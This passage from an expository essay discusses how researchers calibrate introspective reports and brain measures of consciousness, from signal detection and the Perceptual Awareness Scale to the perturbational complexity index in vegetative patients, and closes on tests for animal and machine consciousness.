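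Inferring consciousness from the M-ratio requires several more assumptions. Michel describes an imaginary world in which people base their ratings on all of their conscious information and nothing else, use that information perfectly, and never hallucinate a stimulus. In that world, an M-ratio of 0.7 would mean that conscious perception accounted for 70% of a person's sensitivity. Real people rate their answers imperfectly even when they see clearly. For instance, they pay too much attention to evidence for the answer they chose and too little to evidence against it. An M-ratio of 0.7 could therefore occur without any unconscious perception.

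The most important assumption is that unconscious information affects ratings less than it affects answers, and some direct evidence supports it. In 2014, Vlassova and colleagues asked people to judge which way a cloud of dots was moving. Beforehand, they showed other moving dots to one eye and suppressed them with a more striking display in the other eye. People could not tell better than chance whether the suppressed dots were moving together. Yet when those dots had moved in the same direction as the later ones, people judged the later ones more accurately. Their confidence and their meta-d′ stayed the same, so the extra information affected their answers without affecting their ratings. A sceptic about reports can accept this result, because the evidence that people could not detect the suppressed movement came from their performance rather than their reports.

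Another way to deal with bias is to use a two-interval task. In Peters and Lau's experiment, people bet on one of two intervals. A strict person would be equally strict about both, so her strictness would not push her towards either one. Signal detection theory predicts that Ana and Ben, who each have a d′ of 2, would both pick the interval containing a shape about 92% of the time, even though they differ greatly in when they say "seen".

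Michel thinks such tasks solve the problem of the response criterion, even if some bias towards one interval may remain. But he thinks Peters and Lau's version sets too high a bar for counting perception as unconscious, because of the problem of the greyish blob. GY's case raises a further difficulty, since he chose well between intervals while denying that he saw a target in either. The task no longer includes its only question about seeing, which was whether the signal was strong enough to count as seeing. If comparing two unconscious signals can guide the choice between intervals, then a good choice does not show that the person experienced anything.

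### When a procedure is accurate enough

None of these corrections is perfect, and Michel thinks it unreasonable to demand perfection. On his account, a procedure is accurate enough for a given purpose if a more accurate one would have produced the same outcome. Galileo's telescope was crude, as Michel points out elsewhere, but with a better one Galileo would still have concluded that the Moon has craters.

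Michel's example from consciousness research is a 2010 experiment by Rounis and colleagues. They used magnetic pulses to disrupt activity in the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain. They found that people became less conscious of stimuli than they had been before the pulses, and less conscious of them than people who received sham stimulation. Their measure surely contained errors, but Michel argues that if the errors were the same with real and sham stimulation, they cannot explain the difference between the two.

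Equal errors distort the size of a result more than its direction. Suppose that stimulation lowers the average evidence from a shape from 2 to 1. Ana's "seen" answers fall from 84% to 50%, while those of someone with a very strict criterion of 3 fall from 16% to 2%. The strict observer's decline looks less than half as large as Ana's. A researcher could use either observer to find out whether stimulation has an effect, but could compare its effects in two groups of people only if the groups were equally strict.

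It is also doubtful that the errors were equal in this case. Michel himself argues that systems in the prefrontal cortex produce both confidence and visibility ratings. Disrupting that region might therefore make people worse at rating their experiences without changing the experiences. If so, stimulation would alter the detection procedure whether or not it also altered the experiences, and a change in ratings would not by itself show a change in experience.

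Bor and colleagues failed to replicate the effect in 2017, and a published reply disputed whether their experiment was a fair test of it. The accurate-enough standard cannot settle that dispute. Errors that are equal in two conditions don't create a difference between them, but in a small experiment chance can create a difference or hide a real one.

### Abilities that depend on introspection

Spener proposes a way to find out where introspection is reliable without modelling how it works. People often rely on introspective judgements to exercise everyday abilities. A birdwatcher focuses her binoculars by turning the wheel until she judges that things look sharp to her. Someone in a restaurant chooses between a large and a small pizza by judging how hungry she feels. If these judgements were usually wrong, it would be hard to explain why people are good at such things. According to Spener,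 it is rational to trust an introspective judgement when doing so helps to explain why someone has such an ability.

Sceptics sometimes say that people are overconfident about their own minds because nobody ever corrects them. Spener replies that people find out about their mistakes all the time, for example when misjudging their own experience leaves them with a blurred view of a bird or a half-eaten pizza. Psychologists can also test whether people have the abilities they think they have. Eyewitnesses, for example, are often less accurate than most of us assume.

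This strategy addresses both parts of Goldman's problem of calibration. By comparing occasions when people succeed and fail, researchers can learn when introspection works well, such as when people are alert and undistracted. They can also learn what it is accurate about, and in how much detail. Most people can order roughly the right amount of food but not exactly the right amount, so there is reason to trust "I'm very hungry" but little reason to trust anything more precise. Spener concludes that introspection tends to be accurate about such middling matters. Successful focusing does not support anyone's opinion about how far the clear area extends into the edge of vision.

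The strategy helps less with Ben, because success at a task shows that a person's judgements rise and fall with something relevant, but does not reveal a steady bias in how she describes her experience. If Ben described every view as a little fuzzier than it looked to him, he would still focus binoculars correctly, because he only has to notice when the view is getting sharper or fuzzier. Someone who calls moderate hunger "ravenous" can likewise learn to order a small pizza when she feels "ravenous". No everyday ability seems to depend on whether a person calls a shape masked after 50 milliseconds "seen" or "not seen".

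### Irvine's demand for a stable baseline

In 2019, Irvine considered whether scientists could rescue introspective reports by learning more about how people produce them, and replied that they would need something stable to start from. To find out how motivation changes a person's reports, researchers have to know whether the person's experience stayed the same while the motivation changed. They can't learn this from the reports, because the reports are what they are trying to understand. They therefore have to take their baseline from outside introspection, which brings back Irvine's objection that choosing a reference means taking a side in the theory of consciousness.

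The clock example supports part of this, since physicists also needed something steady to measure the effect of collisions. But a baseline that works for one purpose may not work for another. Fleming and Dolan knew on each trial whether the letters formed a word, so they knew whether the volunteer's answer was right and whether her bet had been a good one. This was enough to show that her dislike of losing money was distorting her bets, without assuming anything about what she experienced. The computation of meta-d′ uses the same kind of baseline, so Irvine's objection does not apply to either method as a model of how people judge their own performance.

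The objection that calibration is arbitrary applies at the next step, when researchers treat a corrected bet or rating as a sign of consciousness. Whether an answer is correct does not show whether conscious or unconscious information produced it, so researchers must also assume that ratings depend mainly on conscious information. This assumption does not come from the model of the bias, but it is more than a theoretical preference because the experiment with suppressed dots supports it.

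### Perceptual bias and reporting bias

Even the claim that a bias lies in how people respond needs evidence. A change in the criterion can reflect a change in perception, as Michel shows with the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which a line looks shorter if the tails at its ends point inwards. Many researchers wrongly assume that a change in d′ reflects a change in perception, while a change in the criterion reflects only how people answer.

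Suppose people have to say whether a line is short (5 cm) or long (7 cm), and answer "long" when it looks longer than 6 cm. Adding inward-pointing tails to every line makes them all look shorter, so people answer "short" more often. They can still tell the two lengths apart equally well, so d′ stays the same and only the criterion changes. People who saw the lines correctly but had a reason to prefer the answer "short" could produce the same d′ and criterion. Michel and Lau's doubt about how to interpret GY's criterion therefore also applies to Ben's.

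Researchers can sometimes separate the two with an additional task. Sánchez-Fuenzalida and colleagues shifted people's criterion either with the illusion or by paying more for one of the answers. When people then reproduced the lines, only the illusion affected the lengths they produced.

Gallagher and colleagues used confidence ratings instead. Staring at dots that drift left makes later dots seem to drift right, and this made people more likely to answer "right" and to be confident in that answer. When the experimenters told people which answer to give if they were unsure, their answers shifted by a similar amount but their confidence did not. Michel cautions that the method works only when answers and confidence do not shift together. If they do, people may be seeing differently, or they may have changed their standards for both.

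Iemi and Busch studied why people are more likely to report a stimulus, though no more accurate, when their neurons happen to be excitable just before it appears. They reasoned that if excitability strengthens sensory signals, it should help people pick which of two intervals contains a pattern. It should not help when one interval contains a left-tilted pattern, the other contains a right-tilted one, and people have to pick the left-tilted one, because it would strengthen the signals for both tilts. If excitability only made people readier to say yes, it should affect both choices. They found that it affected detection but not discrimination, and concluded that it changes what people experience and not how they decide.

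The evidence justifies the claim that excitability changes sensory signals. Whether it also changes experience depends on how closely experience follows those signals. A model of bias is therefore first a model of reporting, and experiments like these can turn it into a model of perception. To draw conclusions about consciousness from the model, researchers need to add a principle that connects perception to consciousness. That principle may be well supported, as it is for ratings and suppressed dots, but researchers cannot get it by fitting the model to people's answers.

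Researchers could ask Ben to adjust a second shape, shown for as long as he likes, until it looks as faint as the masked one. If he makes it about as faint as Ana does, his reluctance to say "seen" probably comes from how he reports. If he makes it fainter, he probably perceives the masked shape less clearly than she does. But if everything looks fainter to Ben than to Ana, the second shape will look fainter to him too, and his settings will match hers.

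## Using a calibrated procedure on new tasks and new subjects

Suppose researchers have worked out how strict Ben is when he says whether he saw a masked shape. They will want to use this when he has to name the shape instead, and perhaps with a patient who cannot press a button. Checking a procedure is useful mainly because it lets researchers trust the procedure where they have nothing to check it against. For that, they need some reason to think that what they learned in the original setting holds in a new one.

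### One triangle with two ratings

Irvine argued in 2019 that reports of experience do not carry over even between very similar tasks. She grants that people can usually tell which of two experiences is clearer, much as a thermoscope shows which of two things is warmer. But to compare ratings from different people and experiments, researchers need fixed points, conditions that ought to produce the same reading on every instrument. The most useful fixed point would be at the bottom of the scale. If the lowest rating always meant no experience, it would mark the boundary between conscious and unconscious perception.

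In Irvine's example, a screen shows either a triangle or nothing for 50 milliseconds. You say whether anything was there and rate the clarity of your experience from 1 to 5. With practice you will do well, and you will probably give the triangle a high rating. In a second task, the screen shows either a triangle or a square for 50 milliseconds, and you say which. This is harder, so Irvine expects you to give the triangle a lower rating. If the same stimulus produces the same experience, you have given one experience two different ratings.

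Suppose you rate the triangle 4 in the first task and 2 in the second. If a researcher had learned from the first task that people give a 2 only to shapes they hardly noticed, she would conclude that you hardly noticed the triangle in the second task, even though you had called it clear a few minutes earlier.

Irvine supports this thought experiment with evidence that confidence varies with task difficulty, and that clarity ratings vary with confidence. She also cites an experiment in which people's answers to an identification question affected how they rated their awareness. Ratings at the bottom of the scale are no more reliable, because people's readiness to report "no experience" varies with the task, its difficulty and their motivation. In *Response to comment on ‘Criterion placement threatens the construct validity’*, Fahrenfort and colleagues note that the lowest step of the PAS,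 as its creators describe it, should apply only to stimuli that people truly did not see, yet their penalties changed how people used the scale.

Irvine's conclusion depends on the triangle looking the same in both tasks. It may not, since someone who has to tell triangles from squares will attend to the corners. In experiments with briefly shown pairs of letters, people reported low or moderate visibility more often when they compared the letters' physical features than when they applied a rule about meaning. The task may have changed how people rate what they see, but it may also have changed what they see, in which case both sets of ratings might be accurate.

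Researchers could investigate this by mixing blanks, triangles and squares and revealing the question only after the shape has gone. You wouldn't know the question while looking at a triangle, so it couldn't affect how you looked at it. If you still rated the triangle lower when asked which shape it was, you probably changed your standard for rating, although the question might also have affected your memory.

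The word "clear" is also ambiguous. It may have been clear to you that something was there, but not how many corners it had. A 4 and a 2 could then both be correct, because they answer different questions. Asking about the corners in both tasks would fix this. The PAS leaves less room for confusion than a bare scale from 1 to 5, because noticing something without knowing its shape counts as a "brief glimpse" in either task.

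Irvine considers the reply that clarity means different things in different tasks. She answers that a property whose meaning shifts with every small change of procedure is no use for finding the boundary of consciousness. Her objection is good against questions about clarity in general, but weaker against questions about a named feature.

Boiling water was not a stable fixed point either until scientists specified the conditions. But they could move a thermometer from a metal vessel to a glass one and be fairly sure that the thermometer had not changed, whereas a new task may change both what Ben sees and how he rates it. This makes fixed points harder to find for reports than for thermometers, but Irvine's example does not show that there are none.

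### Reusing the Perceptual Awareness Scale

Most researchers who use the PAS adopt its four original steps rather than asking their own participants to build a new scale. In *The Perceptual Awareness Scale* (2021), Overgaard and Sandberg defend this practice as long as the new task does not differ too much from the original. They would not be surprised if participants settled on a different number of steps for other stimuli. In a 2006 experiment by Christensen and colleagues, pilot participants had trouble telling a weak glimpse from an almost clear experience. They used each of these steps on only about one trial in six, so the experimenters merged the two.

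Overgaard and Sandberg therefore regard the PAS as a method for developing a scale with participants rather than a fixed set of labels. They have used the same approach to make scales for hearing and for people's sense of control over their actions. This partly answers Irvine, because researchers can make a new scale where the old one doesn't fit. But a "brief glimpse" on one scale need not correspond to anything on another, and researchers wanted fixed points so that they could compare experiences across tasks.

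Even the original labels need explanation. Overgaard and Sandberg report that beginners often say "no experience" when they have seen something but have no idea what it was, which makes unconscious perception look more common than it is. They recommend at least 40 practice trials, interrupted to ask people why they chose a rating. In their own experiments, much of the change in how ratings relate to accuracy happened during this practice. They acknowledge that it is hard to know whether such a change occurs because people's experiences have changed or because people have learned to match their ratings to their accuracy. The second possibility would bring back Irvine's worry about trained agreement.

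Researchers often alter the scale. *Choose your own PAS?* observes that the PAS has no official labels or instructions, and that researchers adapt it to their tasks, often without saying how or giving a good reason. *Unconscious cognition without post hoc selection artifacts* criticizes changing the labels, but also criticizes the original wording for being mostly about detecting a stimulus rather than discriminating its features. According to *A theory of visibility measures in the dissociation paradigm*, a measure of awareness is valid only for a particular task, and has to measure awareness of the feature that matters in that task.

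These demands conflict. If a researcher keeps the original wording, she may be asking about the wrong feature, but if she changes it, she cannot assume that earlier results still apply. She could include some trials of the original task, with the original wording, in each new experiment. If her participants used the old steps as earlier participants had, she would at least know that they were not unusually strict or lenient.

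### Clarity and degrees of consciousness

Even if everyone used the four steps in the same way, researchers would still need to know what the steps measure. Philosophers of science call this the problem of coordination. The height of mercury in a tube indicates temperature only if the two are related in some regular way, but it is hard to discover that relation before one can measure temperature. Michel argued in *The Mismeasure of Consciousness* (2019) that users of the PAS had overlooked this problem.

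Researchers use the PAS to measure how conscious someone is of a stimulus, and treat a clearer experience as a more conscious one. Michel objects that clarity may be a property of what a person experiences and not of her consciousness of it. Someone looking at a blurred photograph, for example, may be fully conscious of something blurry. The philosopher U. T. Place used the term "phenomenological fallacy" for the general mistake of attributing the properties of what we experience to the experience itself, such as concluding that the experience of seeing a green tree is green.

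Michel thinks the agreement between PAS ratings and accuracy does not help, because a sharper visual representation of a shape could raise both, however conscious of the shape someone is. He later argues that agreement with d′ is a reason to trust reports. The two arguments are compatible if the later one supports using reports to find out *whether* someone is conscious of a shape, and the earlier one concerns using them to find out *how* conscious she is.

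The distinction affects the search for the brain activity behind consciousness. One candidate is the visual awareness negativity, an electrical signal at the back of the head about 200 milliseconds after a stimulus. Another is the P300, a signal further forward at about 300 milliseconds. Andersen and colleagues could predict people's PAS ratings from activity at the back of the brain in the earlier period, but not from prefrontal activity in the later one. They took this to favour the back of the brain. Michel suggests that the earlier signal might reflect how clearly the visual system represents the stimulus, and that the later one might reflect the person becoming conscious of it.

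Overgaard and Sandberg reply that Michel never defines "levels of consciousness". They think his criticism assumes something like a higher-order theory, on which a mental state is conscious because the person represents herself as being in it. On such a theory, the strength of this representation could vary separately from the clarity of what she sees. Skóra, Del Pin and colleagues, in *No validity without a theory* (2021), similarly object that Michel's claim holds only given theoretical assumptions that users of the PAS probably do not share.

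Overgaard and Sandberg discuss the experience of seeing a person who is too far away to recognize. They say that some parts of the experience, such as the person's position and outline, are clear and stable, while the face is not. A higher-order theorist might call this strong awareness of something unclear, but once the clear and unclear parts have been described, there is nothing left for a separate "strength of awareness" to explain.

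They also object on empirical grounds. In an experiment by Sergent and colleagues, the later brain signal was absent whenever people rated visibility at 10 or lower on a 21-point scale. If that signal marks the start of consciousness, people gave graded reports of stimuli they had not consciously seen. Michel could say that unconscious information influenced their ratings. But the more he relies on that possibility, the harder it becomes to use ratings as evidence of consciousness, as he does elsewhere.

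Their complaint that Michel's view would discredit a large body of research is less persuasive, since a widely used procedure can still be invalid. But they are right that he doesn't say what people should report instead of clarity.

Michel's argument requires only that clarity and degree of consciousness could differ. If consciousness has no degrees beyond the richness and stability of what someone experiences, the PAS isn't missing anything. This is a disagreement about what consciousness is, and researchers cannot settle it by comparing PAS ratings with accuracy.

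A procedure calibrated on one kind of stimulus can mislead researchers when they switch to another. In a masking experiment, the shapes that look unclear are usually also the ones that people barely notice, so a low rating indicates both. A blurred photograph that stays on the screen for three seconds is unclear but impossible to miss. If researchers interpreted a low rating of the photograph in the same way, they would wrongly conclude that people were barely conscious of it.

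### A brain measure for people who cannot report

Volunteers with healthy vision developed the PAS, but researchers have also used it with patients. *Seeing without Seeing?* describes its use with GR, a blindsight patient who reported no visual experience in the upper right part of the visual field. Overgaard and Sandberg conclude that GR's abilities depended on vague conscious perception, and mention that another group found the same in a second patient. Their conclusion assumes that GR meant by "weak glimpse" roughly what healthy volunteers mean, though the researchers could at least discuss the scale's steps with GR.

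Some people cannot communicate at all after a severe brain injury. Patients in a vegetative state are awake at times but show no responses that suggest awareness, while patients in a minimally conscious state show occasional, fleeting signs of it. *A Theoretically Based Index of Consciousness Independent of Sensory Processing and Behavior* (Casali, Gosseries and colleagues, 2013) introduced the perturbational complexity index (PCI), a brain measure that researchers can use with both groups. They use it to assess whether someone is conscious at all, or able to be, rather than whether she is conscious of a particular stimulus. Reversing the arrangement in the earlier examples, they take reports as the reference and calibrate the brain measure against them.

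To calculate PCI, a researcher holds a coil against the patient's head and sends a brief magnetic pulse into the cortex, while electrodes on the scalp record how the brain responds. A single response is noisy, so researchers typically average more than 100, according to *Clinical utility and prospective of TMS–EEG* (Ziemann, Bai and colleagues, 2026). They then estimate which parts of the cortex the pulse activated during the next 300 milliseconds, as *Evaluating the Effect of Repetitive Transcranial Magnetic Stimulation on Disorders of Consciousness* explains. They record the result as a table with a 1 or 0 for each place and moment, and compress the table with an algorithm that exploits repetition, like the one used to make zip files.

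PCI is low if the response stays near the coil, because the table is then mostly 0s and compresses well. It is also low if the whole cortex responds in unison, because the rows then repeat. PCI is high when many areas respond in different ways, which happens only if they influence one another. The patient doesn't have to understand an instruction or move.

Casarotto, Comanducci and colleagues first measured PCI in 150 people who could say whether they had been conscious (*Stratification of unresponsive patients by an independently validated index of brain complexity*, 2016). Some were healthy and others had brain injuries. The measurements covered wakefulness, unconsciousness and "disconnected consciousness", in which someone has experiences but is cut off from her surroundings, as in a dream. A single cut-off, which *Beyond the brain* gives as about 0.31, separated the conscious conditions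 from the unconscious ones without error.

Casarotto and colleagues then applied the cut-off to 81 patients who could not communicate. Of the 38 in a minimally conscious state, 36 (94.7%) had high values. Nine of the 43 in a vegetative state also had high values, and Casarotto and colleagues suggest that these nine may have a capacity for consciousness that their behaviour does not express. The values credited to the 2013 paper did not overlap between the two groups, ranging from 0.19 to 0.31 for vegetative patients and from 0.32 to 0.49 for minimally conscious ones.

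Reports are a better reference here than in most masking experiments. Ben's strictness about faint shapes hardly matters if the question is whether he was experiencing anything at all. The main weakness of reports is that people can describe sleep or anaesthesia only afterwards, so someone who forgot a dream would be counted as unconscious. Many crude measures would also pass a test that only compared wakefulness with deep unconsciousness. Including cases of disconnected consciousness makes the test harder, because a measure that detected only responsiveness would miss them.

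The perfect score still overstates the test's accuracy a little, because Casarotto and colleagues chose the cut-off to fit the same 150 people. A test can also score perfectly by luck. One that made no false-positive errors in 50 unconscious people could still have a true false-positive rate as high as about 6%. But 6% of 43 patients is fewer than three, so false positives at that rate do not easily explain the nine positive results.

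### What must stay the same in the new group

The nine patients are therefore conscious, or at least capable of it, unless PCI is related to consciousness differently in vegetative patients than in the benchmark group. To rule that out, researchers have to assume that a severe injury does not give unconscious people high values or conscious people low ones. But an intact region of cortex might still respond in a complex way in someone who experiences nothing, and a conscious patient might have a low value because the pulse reached damaged tissue.

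The number of conscious patients implied by the result changes a great deal with these assumptions. The error rates in this table are invented.

| Assumed errors among vegetative patients | Conscious patients implied among the 43 |
|---|---|
| None | 9 |
| 1 in 10 unconscious patients has a high value | About 5 |
| About 1 in 5 unconscious patients has a high value | 0 |
| Half of conscious patients have a low value | 18 |

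The worry is realistic, given what has happened with other brain measures. *Illuminating consciousness* notes that the P300 accompanies awareness in some experiments with healthy people and has revealed hidden consciousness in some vegetative patients, but also occurs in coma, where researchers have treated it as a false positive. Synchronized high-frequency (gamma) activity once looked like a sign of consciousness, but it can persist under anaesthesia and in dreamless sleep.

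The cause of the injury matters too. The strength of the brain's alpha rhythm is more informative about patients whose brains were deprived of oxygen than about patients with other brain injuries, while the slope of the EEG spectrum has shown diagnostic value only in the second group. A researcher who calibrated either measure on one group could be badly wrong about the other.

PCI has passed some intermediate tests. The benchmark group included people with brain injuries, so injury alone does not break the link between PCI and consciousness. Minimally conscious patients are more severely affected, and nearly all had high values. In *Dissociations between spontaneous EEG features and the Perturbational Complexity Index*, Casarotto, Hassan and colleagues later found values indicating a capacity for consciousness in every minimally conscious patient they examined, even though some had an ordinary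 EEG dominated by slow waves, with very little alpha activity.

Changes within patients provide further evidence. Twenty minimally conscious patients scored higher on both the standard behavioural scale and a faster version of PCI after a course of magnetic stimulation than after a sham treatment. This is what one would expect if the link survives the injury, although the treatment may have improved behaviour and PCI by separate routes.

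Most of this evidence concerns missed cases. It suggests that PCI will seldom be low in severely injured patients who are conscious, but it provides little information about how often PCI is high in those who are unconscious. To estimate that rate, researchers would need patients with comparable injuries who everyone agrees are unconscious. People in deep coma are the obvious candidates, although their condition differs from the vegetative state in other ways.

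The primacy objection has little force for patients who cannot report. Researchers may have learned from reports what a high PCI means, but these patients have given no reports for the index to conflict with.

Researchers can also look for other signs of consciousness in the nine patients. Some vegetative patients can respond to requests by changing their brain activity. If patients with high PCI did this more often than patients with low PCI, that would strengthen the case that the high-PCI patients are conscious. *Beyond the brain* reports that PCI values above about 0.31 predict a good recovery, but this is weaker evidence, because a well-preserved brain might recover from a period in which the person experienced nothing.

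### Extending a test in steps

In 2010 Nicholas Shea and Tim Bayne recommended natural kind reasoning as a more systematic way to assess consciousness in vegetative patients. The usual method looks for brain activity showing that a patient can still do something voluntary, such as follow an instruction. Shea and Bayne argued that this leaves open whether patients who fail are conscious. They proposed checking how much a patient retains of the cluster of abilities and brain processes that go with consciousness in healthy people. A patient who can neither speak nor follow instructions might still show enough of the rest to suggest consciousness.

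One strategy in *Tests for consciousness in humans and beyond* (Bayne and colleagues, 2024) is to start with people whose consciousness is little disputed, move to groups that differ from them somewhat, and revise the tests along the way. The work on PCI roughly fits this strategy. It moves from healthy people to injured people who can talk, then to patients who show fleeting signs of awareness, and finally to patients who show none.

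Small steps help only if researchers can check the link between a measure and consciousness at each one. Suppose this link has an independent 90% chance of surviving each move to a new group. After five moves without a check, the chance that it still holds is about 59%. If researchers confirm the link after the fourth move, the chance after the fifth is 90%. But checks get harder with each step, because the groups that most need a test show the fewest other signs of consciousness.

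The parts of a cluster may also occur separately outside the group in which researchers found them together. In blindsight, for example, patients can discriminate stimuli that they report not seeing. This raises the question of which parts matter, and a vegetative patient with half of the cluster would raise it on a larger scale. Shea and Bayne's method also assumes that the cluster has a single underlying cause. If several mechanisms merely tend to work together in healthy brains, there may be no good answer to how much of the cluster is enough.

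Jonathan Birch and Leonard Dung have applied similar reasoning to animals and machines. In *The search for invertebrate consciousness* (2022), Birch suggests that conscious perception facilitates a cluster of cognitive abilities in humans, and that researchers should look for the same cluster in invertebrates and test whether masking a stimulus disrupts it. Michel's criticism of the masking experiments on learning applies here too, because a mask might disrupt the abilities just by weakening the signal. In *Tests of animal consciousness are tests of machine consciousness* (2023), Dung argues that such a cluster would also be evidence of consciousness in a machine. Engineers could build an unconscious machine just to pass the tests, so he would discount any system designed for that purpose. He proposes them only as positive tests, so a machine that fails them might still be conscious.
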